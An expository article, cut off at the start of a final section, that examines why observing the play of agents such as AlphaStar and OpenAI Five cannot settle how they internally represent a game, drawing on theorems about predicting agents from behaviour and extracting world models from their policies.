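# Why behaviour alone does not reveal how large game-playing agents represent the game

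## Game-playing agents and what they represent, from Atari to StarCraft II

A game-playing agent is a program that receives information about a game and chooses moves in it. Many of the strongest agents are trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network starts out playing poorly and improves by trial and error, guided by a score or by the result of the match. By 2015, agents trained this way had reached human level on a large share of the games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. In 2019, such agents beat professionals at Dota 2 and StarCraft II, two far larger video games.

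It is hard to find out what such an agent knows about its game, because nobody wrote that knowledge in. Ordinary game programs are easier to inspect. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), language models wrote C++ programs that play the original StarCraft. Those from the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against three top human-written programs, but a person can still read their code. If such a program stores the last known position of the enemy army, some variable holds it. A trained network consists of millions of unlabelled numerical weights, so people usually start with behavioural analysis, which means inferring what an agent knows or intends from its inputs and actions, without examining its internal states.

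### From observation to action

At each step of play, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a screen or a list of units with their health and position. The network passes the observation, encoded as numbers, through a series of layers, and the intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. The last layer outputs a probability for each available action. The program draws one action according to those probabilities, the game advances, and the agent receives the next observation. The policy is the mapping from what the agent has observed to the probabilities of its actions.

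Training changes the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward become more probable. The usual target is the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward i steps ahead is multiplied by γ^(i−1) for some γ of at most 1 (set out for Atari in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017). Some agents learn the policy directly. Others, such as DQN on Atari, estimate this sum for every action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate.

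A model-free agent learns to choose actions without being given a model of the game's dynamics or being explicitly trained to build one. DQN, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are all model-free. The term describes only how an agent is trained, so a model-free agent may still learn an internal model of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point to model-free navigation agents in which researchers found evidence of internal maps.

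A plain network processes each observation separately, while a recurrent network also takes in activations from its own previous step. These activations, called the hidden state, serve as its memory. The most common type of recurrent network in game-playing agents is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which uses learned gates to control how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add at each step.

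### Hidden information, beliefs and models

Memory matters most when a player sees only part of the game state, which is called partial observability. StarCraft's "fog of war" hides every area where the player has no units. The standard formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process, separates the true state s from the observation o. After action a, the state changes from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the player then receives o with probability O(o | s′).

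An ideal player in this setting would keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given everything observed so far. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over all earlier states s.

Suppose the enemy army is either north or south, with equal probability, and stays put. A scout goes north, where it would spot an army 80% of the time, and sees nothing. The probability that the army is north falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or one in six. Seeing nothing is informative only if the player remembers where the scout went.

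A world model is an internal representation of how the game changes in response to actions. It differs from a situation model, which is an agent's internal record of what is happening in the current game, including what it cannot see and what it expects next. The term "situation model" comes from research on reading, where it means a reader's mental representation of the situation a text describes, as distinct from the text itself (Zwaan, 2015, *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension*). Psychologists have since extended the idea to silent films and audio dramas, according to *Cross-codal integration of bridging-event information in narrative understanding*.

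Usage in AI is less settled. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses "world model" to cover hidden state, observation and dynamics together. Li and colleagues use the term for a representation of the current state alone and leave the effects of actions to future work, so their "world model" is close to a situation model.

In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what a StarCraft II player will observe five seconds after a proposed action. They scored the predicted layout of units by its distance from the true one, so lower scores are better. For the player's own side, the trained model scored 3.46, compared with 8.37 for copying the present observation. For the enemy side, it scored 18.09, slightly worse than the 16.13 for copying. The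 model had learned a good deal about how production and movement work, but training did not help it predict where enemy units will appear, which also depends on things out of sight and on the opponent's intentions.

### Three games and two large agents

In most Atari games, nearly everything relevant is on the screen. Agents commonly receive the last few frames together, which shows which way objects are moving. They choose among at most 18 joystick actions, the full set that *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses for every game. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a map, and each team sees only the parts near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for its agent, while a chess game usually lasts 80 moves.

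In StarCraft II, two opposing players each gather resources, construct buildings and command up to hundreds of units. To learn the opponent's strategy, a player must send units to scout. The number of available actions depends heavily on the interface. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, estimated about 10^8 possible actions for a point-and-click interface, whereas DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives an average of about 10^26 legal actions per step for an interface in which one action can combine a command, a group of units and a target.

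| | Atari 2600 | Dota 2 | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is visible | Nearly everything relevant, in most games | Areas near the team's own units and buildings | Areas the player's own units can see, in full detail only within the camera view |
| Available actions | Up to 18 | 8,000 to 80,000 per step, depending on the hero | About 10^26 per step in AlphaStar's interface |
| Length of a game | Varies; often until the last life is lost | About 45 minutes; 20,000 steps | Around ten minutes, at most about an hour; thousands of actions |
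| Need for memory | Slight in most games; a few stacked frames suffice | High: enemies move out of sight | High: scouting reports go out of date, and early choices matter much later |

AlphaStar is DeepMind's StarCraft II agent. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes its input as a list of up to 512 units and buildings with their attributes, a coarse map, and general data such as resources and the game clock. A deep LSTM combines this input with memory of the game so far, and the network then outputs an action one part at a time: what to do, with which units, where, and how long to wait before looking again. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 human replays. It then trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days in a "league" of agents, where main agents tried to beat everyone and "exploiter" agents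 searched for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. During this phase, a separate part of the network that estimated the chances of winning also received the opponent's observations, so hidden information shaped the training signal even though the policy never received it as input. In December 2018, a preliminary version without the camera restriction beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. The final version used a camera and had a cap on its rate of action. It played anonymously on the public server and reached Grandmaster level with all three races, above 99.8% of ranked players. People disagreed about how much understanding its play showed.

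OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent of Berner and colleagues, observes about 16,000 numbers per step, which encode roughly what a human player could find out by clicking around the map. A single LSTM layer of 4,096 units contains 84% of the network's parameters. Five copies of the network control one hero each. Each copy has its own hidden state, the memory from which researchers later tried to decode the game situation. The agent trained for ten months without human games, playing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. It received rewards for winning and for intermediate successes such as collecting resources. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, team OG, 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. The matches used 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts controlled some decisions, including the order in which heroes bought items.

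### The detector example

In StarCraft II, some units can cloak, which makes them invisible to an opponent who lacks a detector. Suppose two hypothetical trained agents both build detectors at minute six. Agent A has a situation model. Its scout has seen the enemy gather a lot of gas, a resource that advanced units require, while fielding few soldiers. This raises the agent's internal estimate that cloaked units exist, so it builds detectors. Agent B uses the game time, because building detectors at minute six won games in training. AlphaStar's inputs would permit either approach, since they include the game time and leave out most information about invisible enemy units until a detector is present.

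Suppose that every opponent attacks with cloaked units just after minute six. The two agents then do the same thing at the same moment in every game. The record is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses, so an observer who thought A and B equally likely before the first game should still think so after the ten-thousandth. Agent B also casts some doubt on the Physical Intelligence Team's view that competent behaviour under hidden information requires an internal belief over possible states, because a clock is enough as long as opponents keep attacking at the same time.

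If an experimenter has the opponent run the same plan three minutes later, including the gas gathering, agent A builds its detectors near minute nine and agent B builds them at minute six. If the attack instead comes at minute four, B has no detectors and probably loses.

Behaviour can provide different kinds of evidence. An observer may have seen only the games an agent happened to play, against whatever opponents it met. AlphaStar's published replays are evidence of this kind. They show thousands of decisions, but nobody can use them to test what the agent would have done if an attack had come later. Vinyals and colleagues note that their blind, anonymous matches do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

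An experimenter who can arrange the games can test rival explanations of an agent's behaviour by choosing situations in which they predict different actions. For example, the Atari environment used to be fully deterministic: every game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. Machado and colleagues exploited this with an algorithm called the Brute, which searches for a good sequence of actions and then replays the best one found, with an occasional random change. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points and DQN averaged 3,501. The researchers then introduced "sticky actions", a 25% chance at every time step that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. The test showed that the Brute's high score had depended on a memorised routine, but it showed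 much less about what DQN had learned, since many kinds of responsive policy would survive the same disturbance.

OpenAI Five's public games fall somewhere between observed play and designed tests. Outsiders could try any strategy against it, and 29 of 3,193 teams won at least once. But the teams were playing to win, and a loss to an unusual strategy seldom shows which piece of knowledge the agent lacked.

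An experimenter who has the network itself can go further and query it without limit, feeding it any history of observations and reading off the full set of action probabilities, without needing an opponent to cooperate. In the detector example, one could change the clock from 6:00 to 9:00, leave every unit where it was, and see whether the probability of building a detector changes. Queries can also distinguish A from subtler alternatives, such as an agent C that builds detectors by reflex whenever it has seen the enemy gather much gas. C behaves just as A does in the delayed attack. But if the history then shows the enemy spending all that gas on visible aircraft, A's estimate of hidden units should drop, while C still builds detectors.

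The case against behavioural analysis is therefore strong when researchers can only watch an agent play, and much weaker when they can query it without limit. Even then, behaviour does not fully reveal how the agent represents the game. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up move sequences in a stored table. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

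### Why larger games admit more explanations

The Brute shows that Atari agents were never transparent, but an Atari agent's move has comparatively few possible explanations when the agent's only input is a few recent frames. If each observation could take only two values, an agent that receives the last four frames would have 16 possible inputs, and an observer might see its response to all of them. An agent that remembers 100 steps would have 2^100 possible histories, about 10^30. A Dota 2 game runs to 20,000 steps, and each observation contains thousands of values. Any collection of games covers a tiny fraction of the possible histories, so two internal mechanisms that produce the same moves throughout the collection can produce different moves almost anywhere else.

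Fog of war makes it even harder to tell from behaviour what an agent represents. When an Atari agent dodges a missile, the missile is on the screen. But when an agent in Dota 2 or StarCraft II retreats from an empty stretch of map, it may be inferring hidden enemies, remembering one sighting from two minutes ago, or following a habit of retreating at that stage of the game. Regularities in opponents' play, like the punctual attack in the detector example, can also make a fixed habit look like anticipation.

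A choice among 18 equally likely actions conveys about 4 bits of information, and one among 10^26 conveys about 86, so a single StarCraft II action could in principle reveal far more than an Atari action. Much of that extra detail has little or no effect on play, however, because distinct actions can produce similar or even identical behaviour, as Vinyals and colleagues observe. Full game situations also hardly ever recur, so an observer sees only one action sampled from the policy in each and cannot tell whether the agent strongly preferred it or chose it by chance. Delayed consequences make an agent's plans even harder to infer. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that early decisions about which units to build have visible consequences only when armies meet much later, and by then several different plans may fit the same opening.

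AlphaStar's behaviour in StarCraft II was ambiguous in two ways that OpenAI Five's was not. First, AlphaStar had to move a camera to see enemy units in full detail, and it chose in advance when to look next, on average after 370 milliseconds but sometimes after several seconds. If it failed to respond to a threat, it may have misjudged the threat or simply not yet have looked. Second, AlphaStar learned partly by imitating human replays. Human players build detectors at sensible times because they suspect cloaked units, but a network can learn that timing without representing the possibility of cloaked units. OpenAI Five had no human games to copy, but a script set the order of its purchases, which an observer could mistake for foresight.

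## What an agent's actions can and cannot determine in theory

A table can imitate any player of a finite game. If one program keeps a belief state and plans ahead, and another looks up the first program's action probabilities in a table covering every possible history, the two have the same policy, although only the first computes a belief. A behavioural test consists of histories and the actions that follow them, so it cannot distinguish programs with the same policy, no matter which histories it includes or how many.

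Size rules out some of these rivals. No computer could hold a table with an entry for every history of a Dota 2 game, so OpenAI Five could not have used one. But small programs can also share a policy. If the memory units of a recurrent network are renumbered and its weights rearranged to match, the network will make exactly the same choices with its memory laid out differently. One network might store the chance of a hidden army as a probability and another as log-odds, while a third might choose the same action directly from its record of past sightings, without estimating that chance.

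Programs with the same policy will act alike in every future game, so anyone who only wants to predict play can ignore differences in how the programs represent the game. Prediction becomes hard when two agents have acted alike in every game so far but would act differently in the next one.

### What observed play leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an observer can predict an agent's choices in an environment that differs from the one where its behaviour was recorded. They assume that the agent chooses using an internal model, which they write as a structural causal model. This consists of observed variables V, hidden variables U with a probability distribution over their values, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from other variables. In a model of a battle, one function might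 compute the winner from the sizes of the two armies and a hidden variable for luck.

An intervention, written do(Z = z), replaces the function for Z with the constant z and leaves the other functions unchanged. This differs from observing that Z equals z. For example, opponents who attack late may do so because their economy is weak, but an experimenter can also make opponents with strong economies attack late.

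The agent takes the decision d with the highest expected utility Y according to its internal model, where Y lies between 0 and 1. In this framework, a belief is any probability that follows from the model. The model only has to fit the agent's behaviour, and Bellot and colleagues make no claim about the agent's internal workings.

The main assumption is grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows each decision there: P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every d, where the hat marks the agent's model. The observer also knows these probabilities and the utility. But many models give the same probabilities, so the observer cannot tell which one the agent has.

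Now suppose that something fixes Z at z, and that the agent knows this. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every model consistent with the record makes it inferior. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. The first theorem of the paper gives the exact condition for weak predictability. Suppose that the agent sees context c before deciding. Among the recorded cases that followed decision d, let q be the share with both context c and Z = z, let e be the average utility in those cases, and let x be the share in which Z took some other value. The theorem compares two quantities:

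low(d) = e · q / (q + x)

high(d) = (e · q + x) / (q + x)

The observer can rule out decision d\* exactly when some other decision d has low(d) > high(d\*), meaning that the worst the agent could expect from d is better than the best it could expect from d\*. The record does not determine what the agent believes would have happened in the cases counted by x if Z had been z, so low(d) treats them all as failures and high(d) treats them all as successes.

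### Two models of the same patients

In the paper's worked example, an AI system chooses between medical treatments 0 and 1. Z is the patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the patient does well. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the system nor the observer can see. The system is grounded, so it knows how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug that fixes Z at 1.

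Two internal models, J and K, fit all the recorded data. The table lists the outcome Y for each type of patient, first under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1.

| Patient type | Natural Z | Y on record (J and K agree) | Y with Z fixed at 1, in J | Y with Z fixed at 1, in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
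| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

On the ordinary patients, treatment 1 has an expected utility of 0.6 and treatment 0 has 0.4 in both models, so a system with either model prescribes treatment 1. Once the second drug fixes Z at 1, the expected utilities under model J are 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, so a system with model J keeps prescribing treatment 1. Under model K they are 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1, so a system with model K switches to treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, and disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with Z at 1.

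The theorem shows that no other analysis of the same record would help. This example has no context, so both denominators equal 1. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. The expected utility under the second drug could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0 for treatment 1, and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is between −0.4 and 0.8, and in model K it is exactly −0.4. The record narrows the range from the original −1 to 1, but it does not determine which treatment is better under the second drug.

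A different record could have settled which treatment was better. If 90% of patients had naturally had Z = 1, and treatment 1 had cured all of them and treatment 0 none, the worst case for treatment 1 would be 0.9 and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.1. But as the new value of Z becomes very rare in the record, like the late attack in the detector example, both ranges widen towards the full interval from 0 to 1.

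Bellot and colleagues also vary what the observer and the agent know. If the agent is grounded in several environments, in which experimenters have fixed different parts of Z, the ranges shrink. If the agent learns that the mechanism behind Z has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. Weaker assumptions about the agent widen the ranges moderately. For example, if its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. Even when the environment stays the same, the observer cannot determine some of the agent's beliefs from the record. One is how much better or worse the agent thinks the patients with Z = 0 would have done if their blood pressure had been 1. Any answer that keeps their average outcome between 0 and 1 is consistent with the record.

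These results are striking because the observer knows the agent's utility and the outcomes of every decision, and may assume that the agent maximises expected utility in a coherent model. A real StarCraft II agent may have no such model. But the theorem is only about what the observer can know for certain. It covers every model that fits the behaviour, including contrived ones, and does not take into account that training may produce some models more readily than others. An observer can still reasonably favour J over K if something other than the recorded behaviour gives good reason to think J more natural. The paper also shows that extra assumptions about causal structure narrow the ranges.

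### Extracting a model from a general agent

The same three researchers and David Abel also proved a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can reconstruct an environment's dynamics from the policy of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. Conant and Ashby's influential "good regulator" theorem of 1970 seemed to offer a similar result. But Richens and colleagues point out that it establishes only that a controller which makes its environment as orderly as possible has a deterministic policy, and a policy that always outputs the same action is also deterministic.

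The new theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, and its deterministic policy takes a goal as an extra input, so the same history can lead to different actions under different goals. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these together, and the depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its chain. A goal may also include alternatives, in which case achieving any one of them satisfies it.

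The remaining assumption is that the agent is competent. For every goal of depth up to n, it must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability, where δ is its failure rate. This assumption concerns only performance and does not require a particular architecture, training method or axioms of rationality.

To estimate a single transition probability p = P(s′ | s, a), the observer offers the agent a choice between two bets. Both require it to return to state s and take action a there N times. The agent wins the "low" bet if s′ follows at most k of those times, and the "high" bet if s′ follows more than k times. Its first action must indicate its choice, with a for the low bet and a different action b for the high bet. The observer repeats the offer with increasing values of k and records k\*, the first value at which the agent chooses the low bet.

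Suppose p is 0.3 and N is 20. At k = 5, the chance of at most five successes is 0.42, so a perfect agent takes the high bet. At k = 6, the chance of at most six is 0.61, so the agent switches. The observer's estimate of p is (k\* − ½)/N, or 0.275. The agent's first action shows which bet it treats as more likely to succeed, so it never has to play out the bets. Repeating the procedure for every combination of s, a and s′ yields the whole transition function.

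An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is nevertheless at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Twenty attempts correspond to a goal of depth 41. At that depth, the maximum error is about 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. Greater depth can compensate for almost any failure rate below 1. The bound is weakest, in relative terms, for rare transitions, so an imperfect agent need not have learned them.

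The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, an observer can learn nothing about any individual transition probability from its actions, because the agent needs to know only which action is best for each goal. For example, if all actions in an environment have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an observer cannot infer the probabilities from the agent's choices.

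To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained ten agents on each of several amounts of experience. With goals of depth up to 50, the mean error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. These agents learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there from the policy alone, but it does not test whether model-free training produces one.

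### Randomness, hidden states and uneven skill

StarCraft II agents choose actions at random from a distribution and see only part of the game, so they violate two of the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both. For random policies, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that picks between the two bets with a fair coin, and then pursues the chosen one perfectly, always achieves at least half the best possible success rate. Its first action doesn't reveal which bet is likelier to succeed. Below that threshold, the agent must choose the likelier bet more often whenever the two differ enough, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

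The extension to partial observability holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. After its first action, an optimal agent can move at random. The bets have no deadline, so a random walk will eventually pass through state s and take action a there as many times as required, and the number of times that s′ follows depends only on p. The agent has to judge which bet is likelier to win, but it never has to know which state it is in, and it may win a bet without ever finding out that it has won.

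This works because the goals refer to the true, hidden states. If the goals refer to observations instead, recovery can fail. When every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for every goal about observations while its policy is independent of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might also invalidate the result, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. This may apply to StarCraft II, where delay puts a player at a severe disadvantage.

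Uniform competence is also a demanding assumption. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that a suboptimal deterministic agent that considers only the current state will, for any failure rate below 1, exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They replace the global guarantee with a local one. For a single transition, they construct goals whose best achievable success rate depends on that transition alone, and check whether the agent's choices fit the true probability. If they do, the choices determine an estimate of that probability with an error on the order of 1/n plus a term proportional to δ. For transitions that do not pass, any model fitted to the agent's behaviour must differ from the real dynamics. The check requires the true probability, so researchers can use it to certify what an agent has learned about a known game, but not to discover the rules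 of an unknown one.

This local version suits game-playing agents better because they too are likely to be good at some things and poor at others. An agent might be nearly right about the outcomes of common battles but badly wrong about a unit its opponents rarely built.

### What the observer may vary

The limits Bellot and colleagues found are compatible with the extraction theorem because the two results assume different abilities for the observer. In the medical example, the observer has a record of one environment and one goal and must predict what happens after a change. In the extraction theorem, the environment stays the same, and the observer can give the agent any goal and see how it responds.

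Varying the agent's goals alone would not distinguish models J and K in the medical example. Both models assign the same probabilities to every combination of blood pressure and outcome, as long as nobody interferes with Z. An agent's best policy for any goal concerning ordinary patients depends only on those probabilities, so the extraction procedure would return the same numbers for both models. Richens and colleagues note that transition probabilities usually do not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, and that an agent that adapts to new environments must know more than one that adapts to new goals.

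To separate J from K, the observer has to change the environment. It is enough to tell the system that the second drug has fixed Z at 1 and see which treatment it picks. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt generalises this method. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains it with another pair of treatments, where a hidden variable decides which one works. The experimenter sets that variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent so, and raises α until the agent changes its prescription. At that point the two treatments must have equal expected utility for the agent, so the experimenter, who knows the utilities, can solve for the effects the agent believes the treatments have. An agent that responds almost optimally to every such change, including changes that hide some of its observations, thereby reveals an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility.

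Someone who watches an agent's ordinary games is in the same position as the medical observer. A designed test shows how the agent acts in another environment, which narrows the range of possible models. Unlimited queries can in principle reveal a great deal, provided that the agent accepts the relevant questions as input. AlphaStar, for example, has no input through which an experimenter could tell it that attacks will now come three minutes later. The change has to show up in its observations, so the experimenter is testing both whether the agent notices the change and what it expects to follow.

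The theorems also idealise how an agent can be queried. Richens and Everitt's method relies on exact answers to an unlimited number of queries. Levine's list of open problems includes proving a version in which each query returns only one action sampled from the policy. This limitation affects anyone who can only play against an agent, but not someone who has access to its network.

### An agent whose only goal is to win

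AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned to win matches. They have no input through which an experimenter could request another goal, such as reaching a certain position or losing exactly six of the next twenty battles. The extraction procedure requires such requests, so it cannot be used on these agents.

Winning involves many smaller goals, such as holding a base, scouting an opponent and surviving an early attack. An agent that wins against many kinds of opponent must be competent at all of these, which is a fair reason to expect that it has learned a lot about the dynamics of its game. But these goals do not provide the either-or questions on which the theorem's proof depends, because the observer cannot choose which goal the agent pursues and often cannot tell which one it is pursuing.

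StarCraft II also fails to meet the theorem's conditions on the environment. The theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other, but within a match a player cannot undo the destruction of an army or refill an exhausted mineral field. It also requires fixed transition probabilities, but from one player's point of view the opponent is part of the environment, so the probabilities change whenever the opponent changes strategy.

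Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an optimal policy for a single goal reveals about the environment in a simple case. The environment has n states and m actions, the agent sees the state, and the observer initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal for one non-constant reward function then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, because there are mⁿ such policies and, by symmetry, each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.

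In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the optimal policy carries about 46 bits of information about the environment. The transition function has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities, which leaves roughly a fortieth of a bit for each. The optimal policy therefore reveals which action is best in each state but very little about why. StarCraft II has so many states that the total would be enormous, but there would be even less information per probability. The calculation does not apply directly to StarCraft II, because it assumes full observability and a policy without memory. It also measures only how much an observer could learn from the policy, and an agent may contain far more knowledge than its policy for one goal reveals.

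Some agents expose more than their actions. An observer with access to DQN's network can also read its estimates of future reward, known as Q-values. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, studied when Q-values determine a model. For a goal g, the Q-value of action a in state s satisfies

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)], summed over all next states s′,

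where r is the reward on arrival and V is the value of continuing from there. If the observer knows everything except the transition probabilities, each goal supplies one equation, and there is one unknown for every possible next state. In a world where chance plays a part, the general guarantee therefore needs at least as many goals as there are states.

If every action has a single definite result, one goal can be enough, because the observer only has to find the next state whose value matches. This fails when several states have the same value. In a maze with a reward at the exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit, so steps to two equally distant squares have the same Q-value. Letcher and colleagues avoid the problem with a "generic" goal, whose rewards produce no such ties. Winning is a poor candidate for a generic goal because it gives no reward until the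 end of the match, and very different positions can offer the same chance of winning.

In practice, recovery can work with far fewer goals than the guarantees require. Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly perfect dynamics from 20 goals in a small grid world with random teleportation. With a simulated robot arm, four goals were enough, all about the arm's position. They then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model to reach specified speeds, a task the original agent had never learned, and these policies performed almost optimally. So an agent with a handful of goals can encode a broadly useful model even when no theorem guarantees that it will. However, both worlds were small and fully observed, and the method uses numbers from inside the agent as well as its actions.

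### From the rules of change to the present situation

Even fully extracting the transition function from an agent's policy would not show what situation model the agent has, if any. A transition function gives the chances of each next state for a given state and action, but not the game's current state. For example, the policy of the agent that wins its bets by wandering at random encodes the transition probabilities of its world, but the agent may have no information about where it is. Conversely, an agent could remember exactly where it last saw each enemy unit and respond by fixed habits, without representing how the units will move.

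The recovered function also does not show how the agent stores anything. The observer builds it from the agent's answers, and a different program with the same policy would give the same answers. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, which the agent may or may not use for planning, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Levine notes that in the related causal theorem, the model need not be represented inside the agent at all. He also asks whose variables a recovered model uses. The observer decides in advance what counts as a state, perhaps a list of units and positions, while the network may divide the game up differently.

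Agents with different beliefs can make the same choices. Suppose an agent can either hold a ridge or retreat from an army that may be hiding in the fog. It retreats if the expected loss from an ambush is greater than the value of the ridge. One agent puts the probability of a hidden army at 0.4 and the damage at 20 percentage points of winning chance. Another puts the probability at 0.2 and the damage at 40 points. Both expect to lose 8 points, so both retreat if the ridge is worth less than that. If their estimates of probability and damage always differ in ways that offset each other, no number of such choices will distinguish the two agents. Inferring beliefs is even harder when the observer is also unsure of the agent's goal because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is then consistent with many combinations of model and goal.

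A recovered transition model would help because it could identify how much damage the agent expects. The experimenter could then vary the value of the ridge, find the point at which the agent switches from holding to retreating, and calculate the probability of a hidden army that would justify the switch. But that calculation gives a probability for any agent that switches, including one that retreats by habit and has never represented a hidden army. Richens and colleagues raise the same objection to classical theorems, such as Savage's, that derive beliefs and utilities from consistent choices. One may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random.

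## What people inferred from watching AlphaStar and other agents play

In January 2019, DeepMind announced AlphaStar's 5–0 wins over TLO and MaNa. It argued that AlphaStar won because it made better decisions, both in overall strategy and in controlling individual units, rather than because it clicked faster, reacted faster or saw more of the map. DeepMind inferred this from AlphaStar's behaviour and released the replays, so other people could examine the inference.

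### Better decisions or better clicking

AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute in those matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and it took about 350 milliseconds to respond. Its interface gave it one clear advantage, because it received the attributes of every visible unit on the map at once without having to move a camera. DeepMind therefore trained two new agents, one with the same interface and one that had to move a camera. On the company's internal leaderboard, the camera agent was almost as strong as the other.

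The averages are weaker evidence than they look. Five days after publication, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys and kept reassigning units to control groups, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. A few seconds of fighting can decide a StarCraft II match, so an agent with a modest average may still win by controlling its units faster and more precisely than a person could during those seconds.

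The camera comparison is also open to question, because MaNa beat a prototype of the camera agent in an exhibition match. MaNa may have won because the wider view had helped AlphaStar more than the leaderboard suggested, because the prototype had trained for only seven days while the league that produced MaNa's earlier opponents ran for 14, or because MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar agents. One game is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

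A former semi-professional player objected to the contrast between clicking and deciding, arguing that strong players can physically click much faster than they do in a real game but are slowed by the time it takes to work out the next action. On that view, a burst of precise commands is a burst of good decisions, and DeepMind's explanation is correct. But the explanation then implies little about a situation model, because choosing the right target several times a second requires an accurate reading of the units in view and not an estimate of what the opponent is hiding.

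The final version of AlphaStar used a camera and had a cap on its actions, which made speed a less plausible explanation for its wins. One viewer who scored all its games against Grandmasters found that it won about 55% of them. A later version beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four of five games. Another player at the same event won seven of ten games against it, and one observer thought this player had largely worked out AlphaStar's habits by the end.

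### What viewers read into the replays

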